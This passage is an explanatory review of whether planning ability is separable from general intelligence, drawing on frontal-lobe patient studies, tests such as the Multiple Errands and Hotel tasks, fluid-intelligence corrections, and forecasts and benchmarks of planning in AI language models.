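# Is planning separate from general intelligence? Evidence from human executive function and from AI systems

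## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Planning means working out which sequence of future actions would reach a goal, and using that to choose what to do now. General intelligence is a broader notion, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Some neurological patients keep a normal IQ after brain damage but can no longer organise their own lives, which casts doubt on the idea that planning comes with general intelligence. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines with a similar profile, generally capable but poor at anything that takes many steps to produce a result.

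### A forecast of short-sighted AI

*When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?*, posted on the blog Bayesian Investor on 16 November 2023, is a clear early statement of the expectation about machines. Its author expected that within a decade the average worker could hand 90% of their tasks to an AI, but leaned towards thinking that such an AI would not be good at long-term goals, at least for a while. Long-term goals here are those that take a long time and require forecasting the effects of several successive interventions. The author expected that AI systems would for some time match people at most things and yet remain "too short-sighted for rogue AIs to be a major problem". A rogue AI is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the most serious fears about such systems assume that they can carry out a plan over months or years. On this view, those dangers are a few years further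 off than scores on IQ-style tests would suggest.

One reason came from evolution, since few species do anything that calls for planning more than a few days ahead. Beavers build dams and squirrels store food, but the author attributed both to specialised instincts that the animals probably cannot apply to new tasks. General long-range planning has clearly benefited humans, so if it took this long to evolve, it is probably hard to build. But lateness in evolution is a poor guide to difficulty in engineering, since long division came later still and a pocket calculator can do it.

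Children, too, take years to develop the ability to plan, although they would presumably benefit from having it at birth. The post says that a child of three to six may grasp "tomorrow" but struggle with "next month", and that a child of seven to ten can save up for a toy. These stages come from a ChatGPT answer, so they add little evidence.

The argument from causal models is stronger. A system trained on a large dataset learns which things occur together. A child also acts on the world and sees what happens, which is better evidence about causes. For example, a falling barometer is associated with rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Plans consist of interventions, so a system that knows mostly correlations is likely to misjudge the effects of its plans. The author concluded that language models scaled up to roughly human level would still have relatively weak causal models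 and therefore plan relatively badly, though robots might do better.

The author looked for AI systems that already planned and found little reason to change their view. OpenAI had trained a system to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft, which takes human experts about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. But the task requires 11 other items in sequence, and the trainers seemed to have rewarded each of them, so the system had to learn only one new item at a time. Overall, the author guessed that AI planned like a two-year-old and was closer to a four-year-old in its other reasoning.

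That was in 2023. In *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025), the same blogger predicted a mildly superhuman AI programmer in around 2029 and remained unsure whether AIs in 2027 would make good long-term forecasts. By contrast, the forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* treats planning and forecasting as abilities in which language models already beat many people, while their other abilities lag behind.

### Three claims that need different evidence

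The 2023 post conflates several ideas that can be true or false separately. The weakest is the *possibility claim*, that high general intelligence can exist without good planning. One well-documented case, human or machine, would establish it, which is why the patients matter. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is impaired and another is spared. A double dissociation is a pair of cases with opposite patterns.

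Even a single case needs a sound measure of general intelligence, because the test may have missed the ability that the patient lost. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that although language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, this doesn't show that they respond flexibly to a wide range of real-world situations. They prefer to define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they deny that any single number captures it. This definition substantially changes the possibility claim, because a system that cannot plan will miss the many goals that take several steps and will count as less intelligent for that reason alone. Whether the claim is true is a question of fact only if general intelligence means something we can measure without also measuring planning.

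The *lag claim* is that current AI systems are worse at planning than their general ability would lead one to expect. What one should expect depends on the standard of comparison. The Bayesian Investor author used child development. A statistician might instead estimate the general capability factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, and check whether planning scores fall below what it predicts. By either standard, the claim may be true of models from 2023 but false of models from 2026.

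The *scaling claim* is that making AI systems more capable in general does not improve their long-horizon planning at the same pace. Suppose a model that plans like a two-year-old and reasons like a four-year-old is followed, some generations later, by one that plans like an eight-year-old and reasons like a ten-year-old. Planning would still lag by two years, but both abilities would have gained six years, so the scaling claim would be false. To test the claim, researchers need a series of models that have all attempted comparable planning tasks, and a scale on which gains in planning can be compared with gains in general capability.

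Showing that planning lags behind general intelligence in AI systems would show that the two abilities can differ by that much. But a human patient who has a high IQ and cannot keep a schedule is no evidence about whether current AI systems have such a lag.

### Forming a plan and carrying it out

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample planning problem that shows the parts of the process. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In the problem, a traveller has 14 days for three cities: 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. Each travel day counts for both cities. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two, and the traveller wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has to come in the middle because no direct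 flight links the other two cities, and Bucharest has to come last because of the friend. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

Working out the itinerary is *plan formation*. It requires a model of what each action would lead to, here the flight map and the calendar, and a search through the possible orders. *Plan execution* is carrying out the plan step by step without losing track of the goal, the rules or the current state. The traveller has to be at the airport on day 7 and remember on day 9 that London is not the last stop. Keeping the goal in mind is a further requirement that can fail on its own. Someone may have a correct itinerary and feel able to follow it, but lose sight of the goal and stay another week in Reykjavik to enjoy the hot springs. A test that requires only an itinerary does not measure execution or the ability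 to keep the goal in mind.

### A perfect model with a short horizon

An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it looks when it chooses, measured in steps or time. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and option B gives nothing until the third step, when it gives a reward of 10. The agent has a perfect model of both options, so it can correctly answer questions about what happens three steps down either path. If its planning horizon is only one or two steps, it values A at 1 and B at 0, and picks A. If its horizon is three steps, it values B at 10 and picks B, using the same model. Accurate prediction and planning horizon are therefore logically distinct. Whether they separate in practice, in brains or in trained networks, is an empirical question.

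The example also shows that that evidence is hard to interpret. A far-sighted agent will pick A too if it discounts delayed payoffs steeply enough. If it multiplies a payoff by γ for every step of delay, it picks A when 10γ³ is less than 1, which means γ is below about 0.46. A far-sighted agent may also pick A because it expects to make mistakes. If it completes each step of B with probability 0.4, B is worth 10 × 0.4³ = 0.64 on average, so A is the better choice. Success with B doesn't prove a long horizon either. If a trainer gives a reward of 2 for every step along B, the one-step agent will also take B, which is roughly what the blogger suspected of the Minecraft system.

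Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, worked out how far the two properties constrain each other. "World model" has several meanings in AI, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Planning, in their terms, is the process of finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from such probabilities and a goal. They call the number of sub-goals that an agent must reach in order the depth of a goal. If an agent succeeds on all goals up to depth n, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, then its choices alone allow an observer to reconstruct each P with an error of at most

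$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent that always performs optimally (δ = 0), the bound is 0.71 at depth 2, which is nearly useless, and 0.1 at depth 51. Competence over long sequences therefore implies an accurate model. At depth 1 there is no guarantee, and the same paper proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes while its policy contains no information about these probabilities.

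The proof covers finite environments that the agent observes completely; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to more complicated ones. The causal argument of 2023 needs two premises. The proof establishes the first, that no agent can be reliably good at long tasks without a good model of what actions do. No theorem settles the second, that training on text leaves a system without such a model. A good model also doesn't guarantee good planning. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the agent has a model, not that it uses one, and they allow that an agent could have learned a model and still fail at its goals through errors in planning.

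### General intelligence, fluid intelligence and executive function

Psychologists use *g* for the common factor they infer from the positive correlations between different mental tests. IQ scores are estimates of it. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on over a century of such correlations, puts g at the top of a hierarchy of abilities. Below it are broad abilities (16 in the listing that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses), and below those are more than 80 narrow ones. One broad ability is *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve novel problems. In typical tests of it, people find the missing piece in a matrix of patterns or the next item in a series. Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, is a separate broad ability.

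The term *executive function* comes from a different tradition, the study of how people control their own behaviour, and refers to the processes that direct behaviour towards goals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people across ten cognitive faculties, lists six executive functions: setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibiting habitual responses, switching flexibly between tasks, resolving conflicts between competing responses, and working memory (the ability to manipulate information in the mind). It defines planning as formulating a sequence of future actions, and lists carrying out that sequence separately, as part of problem solving.

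Hendrycks and colleagues classify planning differently. They work within Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and put planning under "on-the-spot reasoning", with deduction and induction, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* assigns that whole domain to fluid intelligence. This makes planning part of fluid intelligence, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat the two as separate but closely related. They place fluid reasoning under problem solving, which they describe as relying heavily on planning. Neither classification is evidence about whether the abilities are separate.

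However, they do affect what a score means. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning 1 point out of 100, so on paper a system that could not plan at all might still score 99. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) got 0 on that point and GPT-5 (2025) got full credit, though GPT-5's overall score was only 57. This suggests that the 2023 comparison of AI planning to a toddler's is out of date, at least for plan formation. But the sample problem is a short puzzle that supplies all the facts, which is very different from a project that runs for weeks. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system unable to plan would struggle with long, many-step tasks, but they add that such links between single faculties and real-world performance still need empirical study.

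### How language models are built

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models, which developers train in stages. The first stage is *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check might run a program's tests or verify a sum. More recently, developers have used the same method to train models to write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. This lets a model write down a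 plan, find a fault in it and try another. An *agent* is such a model inside a program that lets it act, for example by running code or searching the web, and read the result before acting again.

The 2023 forecast described AI training as almost entirely a matter of observing correlations. Because of the later stages of training, this premise fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026. In reinforcement learning, a score given at the end of a long sequence can affect the early steps as well as the last one. A model that trains by running code and reading the output is also intervening in a small environment and observing the results. How much planning ability either kind of training produces is an empirical question.

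## Case reports of patients who reason well and cannot organise their lives

Neurologists have described several patients whose cases seem to support the possibility claim. The best-known reports, from 1985, 1991 and 2000, describe people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, who still did well on intelligence tests but struggled with work or everyday life. However, the patients had lost different abilities, only some of which are planning in a strict sense.

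### EVR and the plans he did not follow

A patient known as EVR had led an exemplary life, at work and at home, until a tumour grew beneath his frontal lobes in middle age. The tumour and the operation to remove it destroyed the orbital cortex, just above the eyes, and the lower part of the inner surface of the frontal lobes, on both sides. Afterwards he became estranged from his wife and family and could no longer manage his work or his money. When Eslinger and Damasio reported the case in 1985, these changes had been stable for eight years.

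His measured intelligence was superior (usually an IQ of 120 or above), and the rest of his neurological and neuropsychological examination was normal. Because he had no measurable deficit, people took him for a malingerer. But brain scans showed clear damage to the orbital and lower inner frontal cortex, and none elsewhere. Eslinger and Damasio compared him with patients whose damage was higher on the inner surface or on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and those patients did not show the same changes.

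EVR could describe sensible courses of action, but he didn't follow them. So he could still work out a plan, at least when someone gave him a problem, though his plans no longer influenced his choices. Eslinger and Damasio described impairments of motivation and complex social behaviour.

Perhaps EVR no longer cared enough about distant outcomes, like an agent that can look far ahead but discounts delayed payoffs too steeply to wait for them. Psychologists later developed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to study this kind of choice in patients with prefrontal damage. As Caletti, Paoli and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, the player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Decks A and B bring large rewards and large losses, while C and D bring small rewards and small losses and are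 better overall. The score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B. People with damage in the region that EVR lost tend to keep drawing from A and B. They may be indifferent to later losses, or they may be slow to learn which decks are bad, since Caletti and colleagues note that the score also depends on learning, switching and working memory.

Good answers in the consulting room do not prove that EVR's ability to form plans was intact, because the examiner chooses the problem, states the goal and asks for a solution. At home, EVR had to notice for himself that a situation called for a plan. "Planning deficit" is therefore an imprecise description of his case. His case is good evidence that a high IQ does not guarantee a well-run life, but much weaker evidence that someone with a high IQ can be unable to work out what to do.

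### The Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests

Patients get the same kind of help in most psychological tests as they do in the consulting room. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (Antoniak, Clores and colleagues, 2019) notes that standardised tests rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. The examiner says when to start, and each item sets the next task. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) used two tests that remove this help.

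In the Six Elements Test, a person works on six small tasks in any order. The tasks are fairly simple but open-ended, so it is easy to spend too long on one. A card in front of the person lists a few simple rules. There is no signal to switch tasks, so the person has to remember the remaining tasks and leave one to start another.

A psychologist can score this with the Hotel Task, a related test that Caletti and colleagues used. The person has 15 minutes to spend some time on each of five jobs, such as making up guests' bills, sorting coins and proofreading a brochure. They must also press a button at two set times to open and close the garage gate. The psychologist scores how many jobs the person attempted, how far the time on each job was from the optimum, and whether they operated the gate on time. Suppose the optimum is three minutes per job. Someone who sorts coins for 11 minutes and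 makes up bills for the remaining 4 has attempted only two jobs, and their times are off by 18 minutes in total, even if they sorted every coin correctly.

The Multiple Errands Test takes place among real shops. In the original version, people went to Lamb's Conduit Street in London, near the National Hospital, with a list of errands. Some were simple purchases, such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles. Others took several steps, such as finding the information needed to send a postcard. People also had to be at a certain place at a certain time and follow rules throughout, including one to spend as little money as possible.

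Other researchers have since adapted the test to new places. In the hospital version that Caletti and colleagues used, there are 12 subtasks. The person collects an envelope from a secretary, buys three items, uses the internal phone and posts something to an outside address. They also write down certain facts, such as the price of a snack and the number of parking spaces for visitors. About 20 minutes after the start, they must phone the examiner and state the time, and at the end they must report that they have finished. Two examiners follow and record four kinds of error:

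- an inefficiency, where a better strategy was available;
- a rule break;
- an interpretation failure, where the person misunderstood what a task required;
- a task failure, where the person did not complete a task.

The total is the sum of all four, so a high score is bad.

The examiners offer almost no guidance. In the department-store version that Antoniak and colleagues developed, they go through the tasks and rules beforehand to make sure the person understands them, then answer any question with "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best". The person carries the list of tasks and rules on a clipboard. Since the instructions are always at hand and no single step is hard, neither poor memory for the instructions nor difficulty with a particular step is likely to explain a bad result.

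But many other things can explain a poor score. People with multiple sclerosis, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a history of using several drugs also do worse than healthy people on versions of the test. Antoniak and colleagues regard the test as a way to observe how executive problems affect behaviour, not as a measure of executive function itself. Laboratory tasks are further from real life, but they make it easier to tell which process has failed.

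### Intentions that fail to return

Shallice and Burgess gave their Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests to three people with head injuries that had damaged prefrontal areas. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three scored above 112 on both the verbal and performance halves of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which puts them ahead of nearly four in five people. They also did well on tests of perception and language. Yet all three had severe difficulty with both of Shallice and Burgess's tests. Their typical mistake was to spend too long on one task.

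Two of the three patients did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. Later summaries, including Shallice and Cipolotti's *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, report that all three did. The discrepancy matters because broader executive problems may explain the third patient's failures, without any special deficit in organising tasks.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out ordinary memory problems and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in the situation signalled them directly. For example, suppose someone goes out to buy bread and then a stamp. If the post office is next door to the baker's, they will see its sign and remember the stamp, but if it is round the corner, they have to remember without a prompt. Psychologists call remembering to do something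 in the future *prospective memory*.

Chau and colleagues report that a patient known as ZP had poor prospective memory, although his general intelligence and his memory for the past were average or better. In one experiment, he learned two sets of actions, did something else, and then had to reproduce one of the sets. He could recall both sets but not which one he was supposed to reproduce. In another, he had to respond to an occasional signal while working on a different task. He missed the signal more often than healthy people, although he could repeat the instructions accurately.

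ZP had damage near the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, which roughly corresponds to what anatomists call area 10. AP, the only one of the three patients from 1991 whose injury researchers could locate well, had damage there on both sides. An experiment that Shallice and Cipolotti describe points to the same region. Volle and colleagues asked 45 patients with brain lesions to press a space bar every 30 seconds while doing another task, with a stopwatch to help them. The eight patients with damage to area 10 pressed it every 48 seconds on average, and the others every 32. The eight were unimpaired on control tasks that did not involve timing.

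If this account is right, the 1991 patients had a problem with plan execution. They may have worked out a reasonable schedule for their errands and then failed to return to it. The scores alone don't prove this, because the Multiple Errands Test also requires people to form a plan and solve problems as they arise. The argument rests on the pattern of mistakes and on the explanations that Shallice and Burgess excluded. The failures appeared within 15 to 30 minutes, so these patients had trouble even with short-term goals when nobody reminded them what to do next.

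### The architect who could not begin a design

The third report, by Goel and Grafman (2000), describes the patient most likely to have lost the ability to form plans. He was an architect who had had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe. His IQ was 125, higher than about 95% of people's, and he scored average or better on a wide range of other tests. But he could no longer produce designs, and he had to retire.

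Goel and Grafman asked the patient to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same job to another architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task and remarked that it was very simple. He drew skilfully on his professional knowledge while analysing the problem, but he did not begin a preliminary design until two thirds of the session had passed, and he never fully moved from defining the problem to solving it.

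Goel and Grafman explained this by distinguishing two kinds of step. A *vertical transformation* develops an idea in more detail, as when an architect adds measurements to a rough sketch with a central meeting table. A *lateral transformation* moves to a different kind of idea, such as replacing the table with a row of booths. They thought the patient could still make vertical transformations but had lost the ability to make lateral ones, which they believed depend on the right frontal lobe.

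Studies of a verbal task offer some support. In the second part of the Hayling Sentence Completion Test, the examiner reads a sentence such as "The ship sank very close to the..." and the person has to finish it with an unrelated word, such as "banana". Healthy people soon work out that they can pick an object in the room before they hear the sentence. Shallice and Cipolotti report that in a study of 90 patients with frontal damage, those with damage on the outer side of the right frontal lobe made over three times as many errors as healthy people and rarely used such a strategy. Because the strategy is easy to carry out, these patients seemed not to have thought of it.

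The architect's case also raises a question about what a planning test should contain. Neuropsychologists have mostly studied planning with tower tasks, in which a person moves balls or discs between pegs to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. The start, goal and permitted moves are specified, whereas a design job or a dinner for guests leaves much of this open. Goel, Gossai and colleagues argue in *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* that reliance on tower tasks has reduced planning to looking ahead. They found that damage to area 10 on the right impaired real-world planning, but tower tasks did not detect the impairment. Chau and colleagues describe a similar result in 18 patients with frontal pole damage, who were generally normal on a tower task but did poorly at planning a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of cost and time.

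The architect's task was only partly planning, because a floor plan describes an object rather than a sequence of actions, which is what counts as a plan here. A holiday schedule is such a sequence, so the study of 18 patients makes it more plausible that the architect's difficulty extends to forming plans. The study also suggests that a good score on a puzzle like the three-city itinerary may be a poor guide to how well people plan when they have to decide what the options are.

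### How far these cases can support the claim

Researchers publish single cases because the patients are striking, which makes the cases hard to interpret. Shallice and Cipolotti point out that healthy people also differ a great deal on tests that frontal damage affects, and some gaps between abilities arise by chance. If IQ and planning scores correlate at 0.5 in healthy people and both follow a bell curve, about one in 110 healthy people with an IQ of 112 would score in the bottom 5% for planning. A specialist who sees hundreds of patients could find a few like this. The comparison groups were also small, with nine healthy people for the original Multiple Errands Test and one counterpart for the architect.

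The best evidence that these cases aren't just chance differences between people is that some of the patients had lost the ability to organise their lives. EVR had managed his work and family well for decades, and the architect had practised his profession.

This reply requires us to know what else the patient lost. Doctors seldom have an IQ score from before the injury, so they estimate earlier ability from education and occupation. If the architect's IQ was 140 before his tumour, then 125, though still high, is a considerable decline, and his difficulty with design might be part of a general loss. IQ tests also rely heavily on acquired knowledge, so they may have missed a loss of fluid intelligence. Only studies that measure both abilities can settle this objection. It applies somewhat less to the 1991 patients, because they did well on the performance half of the Wechsler test as well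 as the verbal half.

Damage confined to the frontal pole is rare, and most of the patients had larger injuries. AP's damage extended into area 11, part of the orbital cortex that EVR had lost, so the two may have shared some problems.

All three reports also describe the same pattern of good test scores and poor organisation. Perhaps running errands for an afternoon demands more of the brain than an IQ test, so moderate damage of almost any kind impairs it first. A patient with low fluid intelligence who still ran a household smoothly would count against this explanation and would complete a double dissociation, but none of the patients described above fits that profile. Shallice and Cipolotti report a partial contrast between groups. Seven patients with damage to area 10 were worse at multitasking than eight patients with other frontal damage, but less impaired on abstract reasoning and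 on holding back automatic responses. With only 15 patients this is weak evidence, and because it compares degrees of impairment, it does not show that anyone's everyday organisation had survived a serious loss of reasoning.

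## Group studies of brain damage that measure planning and fluid intelligence together

### Duncan's objection to a normal IQ

In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995), Duncan, Burgess and Emslie objected that a normal IQ can hide a loss of fluid intelligence. The Wechsler test averages scores from many subtests. Some test acquired knowledge, and others, such as spotting what is missing from a picture, correlate rather weakly with fluid intelligence, so a person who has become bad at solving new problems can still get a good total.

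Duncan and his colleagues gave patients both the Wechsler test and Cattell's Culture Fair test, a set of unfamiliar puzzles with shapes. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two scores differed substantially in three patients with frontal damage but not in five with damage elsewhere.

Eight patients are too few to settle much, but Cipolotti and colleagues found similar results in a far larger study. They gave 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult matrix test, to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. They estimated the patients' IQs before the damage by having them read irregularly spelled words aloud, an ability that often survives brain damage. The patients with frontal damage had an estimated average IQ of about 105, close to the healthy group's 107.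 But those with right frontal damage solved only 6.5 problems on average and those with left frontal damage 7.7, compared with 8.7 for healthy people. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not reliably worse than healthy people.

About 43% of the patients with right frontal damage scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, compared with about 7% of healthy people if scores follow a bell curve. The architect's damage was in the same lobe, so he may also have lost some fluid intelligence. But these scores do not show that such a loss is why some patients cannot organise their lives.

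### The multiple-demand network

Duncan's explanation for the link between the frontal lobes and fluid intelligence starts from brain scans, which show that certain regions become more active during very different kinds of mental task. These regions, which Duncan calls the *multiple-demand network*, lie on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, in the anterior insula (a nearby fold of cortex) and along a groove in the parietal lobe, further back. Recordings from monkeys show that neurons in the outer prefrontal cortex change what they respond to when the task changes, which suggests how one network could help with so many tasks.

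*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) describes Duncan's view that the network breaks a complex activity into a series of simpler episodes, selects the information each one needs and manages the move from one to the next. Hard matrix puzzles require this because a person has to work out how the shapes change, then the shading, then the number of lines, and put the results together.

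Breaking a goal into steps is also a large part of forming a plan. So if Duncan is right, people who lose fluid intelligence should get worse at forming plans, and a test of fluid intelligence partly measures the ability to plan. A planning deficit beyond the loss of fluid intelligence would then be more striking.

Researchers disagree about how much fluid intelligence depends on this network. In a 2010 study of 80 patients, Woolgar and colleagues found that those with more damage to the network had lower fluid intelligence. Cipolotti and colleagues point out that among the 44 patients with purely frontal damage, the relationship was not significant after controlling for damage outside the network. In their own patients, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the network predicted scores on Raven's matrices, although damage to one part of it in the right frontal lobe did.

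However, only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, which makes the first comparison weak. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured extent as the share of a patient's lesion that fell inside the network, so a tiny lesion entirely inside it would score 100%. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) instead measured the volume of damaged tissue, and found that it correlated with fluid intelligence at −0.53 in 32 patients. Nine of these patients had also taken part in the 2010 study, and without them the correlation was −0.39. The role of the network is therefore uncertain, but both teams link frontal damage to lower fluid intelligence.

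### How to hold fluid intelligence constant

When patients do worse than healthy people on a test and also have lower fluid intelligence, researchers usually use analysis of covariance to find out whether the lower fluid intelligence explains the worse scores. They estimate how much the test score changes with each point of fluid intelligence within each group, then multiply this by the difference in fluid intelligence between the groups to get the gap expected from fluid intelligence alone. If the real gap is no larger than this, fluid intelligence can explain the deficit, but if it is larger, the patients have some other problem as well.

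Roca and colleagues tested 15 people with schizophrenia and 14 healthy people on part B of the Trail Making Test, in which a person draws a line through scattered numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B). Patients took 165 seconds on average and healthy people 94, a gap of about 70 seconds. A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that the difference in fluid intelligence predicts a gap of about 84 seconds, so it could account for the whole gap between the groups.

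The same people did the Hotel Task, which involves five jobs in 15 minutes. Patients' times were off by a total of 519 seconds, and healthy people's by 289. Differences in fluid intelligence predict only about 15 seconds of this 230-second gap.

Correcting for fluid intelligence can mislead in both directions. If the fluid intelligence test is inaccurate, the correction will be too small, and part of a deficit caused by low fluid intelligence will seem to have another cause. In small groups, a gap that is no longer statistically significant after the correction may still be real.

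### Card sorting, fluency, trail making and the Hotel Task

Roca, Duncan and colleagues had already applied this method to patients with frontal damage in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010). They used several common tests of executive function, including trail making, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and verbal fluency. In the card sorting test, a person works out by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must find the new rule when the examiner changes it. In the verbal fluency test, a person has one minute to say as many words as possible that begin with a given letter.

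The patients did worse than healthy people on all three tests, but the deficits disappeared once the researchers held fluid intelligence constant. A low score on card sorting is therefore not enough to infer a loss of mental flexibility, because a general loss of problem-solving ability explains the score equally well.

The deficit on the Hotel Task remained after the same correction, as did deficits in social cognition, such as understanding what other people think and feel. The researchers linked these deficits to damage near the frontal pole, a region that also seemed to matter in the patients Shallice and Burgess described in 1991.

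The Hotel Task is mainly a test of plan execution. The examiner explains that there is no time to finish the jobs and that the aim is to try all of them, so the instructions more or less contain the plan. People have to think to check the clock, which is covered. Manly and colleagues, who designed the task in 2002, found that patients did better if they heard an occasional sound intended to break their concentration on the current job. The sound did not indicate which job to do next, so patients who improved with it presumably knew what to do and needed only a reminder. A deficit that remains after correcting for fluid intelligence therefore suggests that people can have trouble following a schedule for other reasons. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have drawn up a complicated schedule themselves.

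### Repeats in other conditions

The same group has repeated the comparison in several other conditions, including Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia, with broadly similar results. Goitia, Manes and colleagues (2017) tested 51 people with bipolar disorder whose mood was stable at the time (*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder*). Goitia, Bruno and colleagues (2020) tested 36 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages nerve fibres and their insulation (*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*).

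In schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and multiple sclerosis alike, patients did worse than healthy people on card sorting, fluency and trail making, and none of these deficits remained significant with fluid intelligence held constant. The Hotel Task gave a different pattern, with higher numbers meaning worse performance:

| Condition | Patients who did the Hotel Task | Deviation, patients (seconds) | Deviation, healthy people (seconds) | Deficit with fluid intelligence held constant |
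|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (Roca and colleagues) | 15 | 519 | 289 | Remains |
| Bipolar disorder (Goitia and colleagues) | 19 | 596 | 316 | Remains |
| Multiple sclerosis (Goitia and colleagues) | 31 | 466 | 400 | No significant deficit before the correction |

The trail-making result in the first two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers estimated fluid intelligence from four tests, including part A of the Trail Making Test. Part A is an easier version of part B, so correcting for it was likely to shrink the deficit on part B whatever the cause. The multiple sclerosis study avoided this problem by using only matrix puzzles. After that correction, the trail-making deficit narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.06). When Goitia and colleagues held fatigue constant instead of fluid intelligence, the deficits on all three classical tests remained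 significant, which suggests that fluid intelligence explains these scores better than fatigue does.

Goitia and colleagues were surprised to find no Hotel deficit, because people with multiple sclerosis often complain of difficulty doing several things at once. They suggest that their sample was too small. The healthy people in this study also did worse than those in the other two. Their times were off by 400 seconds rather than about 300, which narrowed the gap between them and the patients.

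Taken at face value, the multiple sclerosis result is the reverse of the others. The patients' fluid intelligence was about one standard deviation below healthy people's, but their Hotel score was only about a third of a standard deviation worse. That would complete a double dissociation, but the figures are also compatible with a real Hotel deficit of about two and a half minutes.

Roca and colleagues also used the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that researchers developed to study choices like EVR's. Healthy people chose the better decks 30 more times than the worse ones, while people with schizophrenia chose the worse decks slightly more often. Fluid intelligence did not explain this difference. In the group's earlier studies, the loss of fluid intelligence failed to fully explain a gambling deficit in only one disease, which strongly affects the lower inner frontal cortex, the area EVR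 had lost. That fits the idea that his trouble was separate from any loss of reasoning, though the task tests how people weigh rewards and losses more than how they plan.

None of these three conditions causes damage confined to one part of the brain, and all the people with schizophrenia were taking antipsychotic drugs. The repeat studies therefore can't show which region the Hotel Task depends on, but they make it less likely that the original finding was a fluke in one group of patients.

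### Deficits that survive the correction on classical tests

Shallice, Cipolotti and their colleagues in London have used the same correction and found that deficits on some classical tests remain after it. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, tested 39 patients with frontal damage and 46 healthy people. In a fluency test with three letters, the patients produced 31 words on average and the healthy people 50. In the Stroop test, a person names the ink colour of colour words, for example saying "blue" when the word "red" appears in blue ink. Patients took 154 seconds for 112 words, and healthy people took 125. Both differences remained significant with fluid intelligence held constant.

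Chan and colleagues found that patients with left frontal damage produced 27 words and those with right frontal damage produced 38, although the two groups had similar fluid intelligence. This difference is harder to dismiss because it hardly depends on the correction for fluid intelligence.

Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues (2020), in *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, found a similar left-sided deficit in a study of 53 patients with frontal damage and 24 healthy people. Correcting for fluid intelligence could make little difference here, because the patients' fluid intelligence was not reliably lower than the healthy people's. The researchers measured it with both Raven's matrices and the performance half of the Wechsler test. They cite evidence that the performance half reflects fluid intelligence well, but it includes the missing-picture subtest, which is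 one of the weaker measures.

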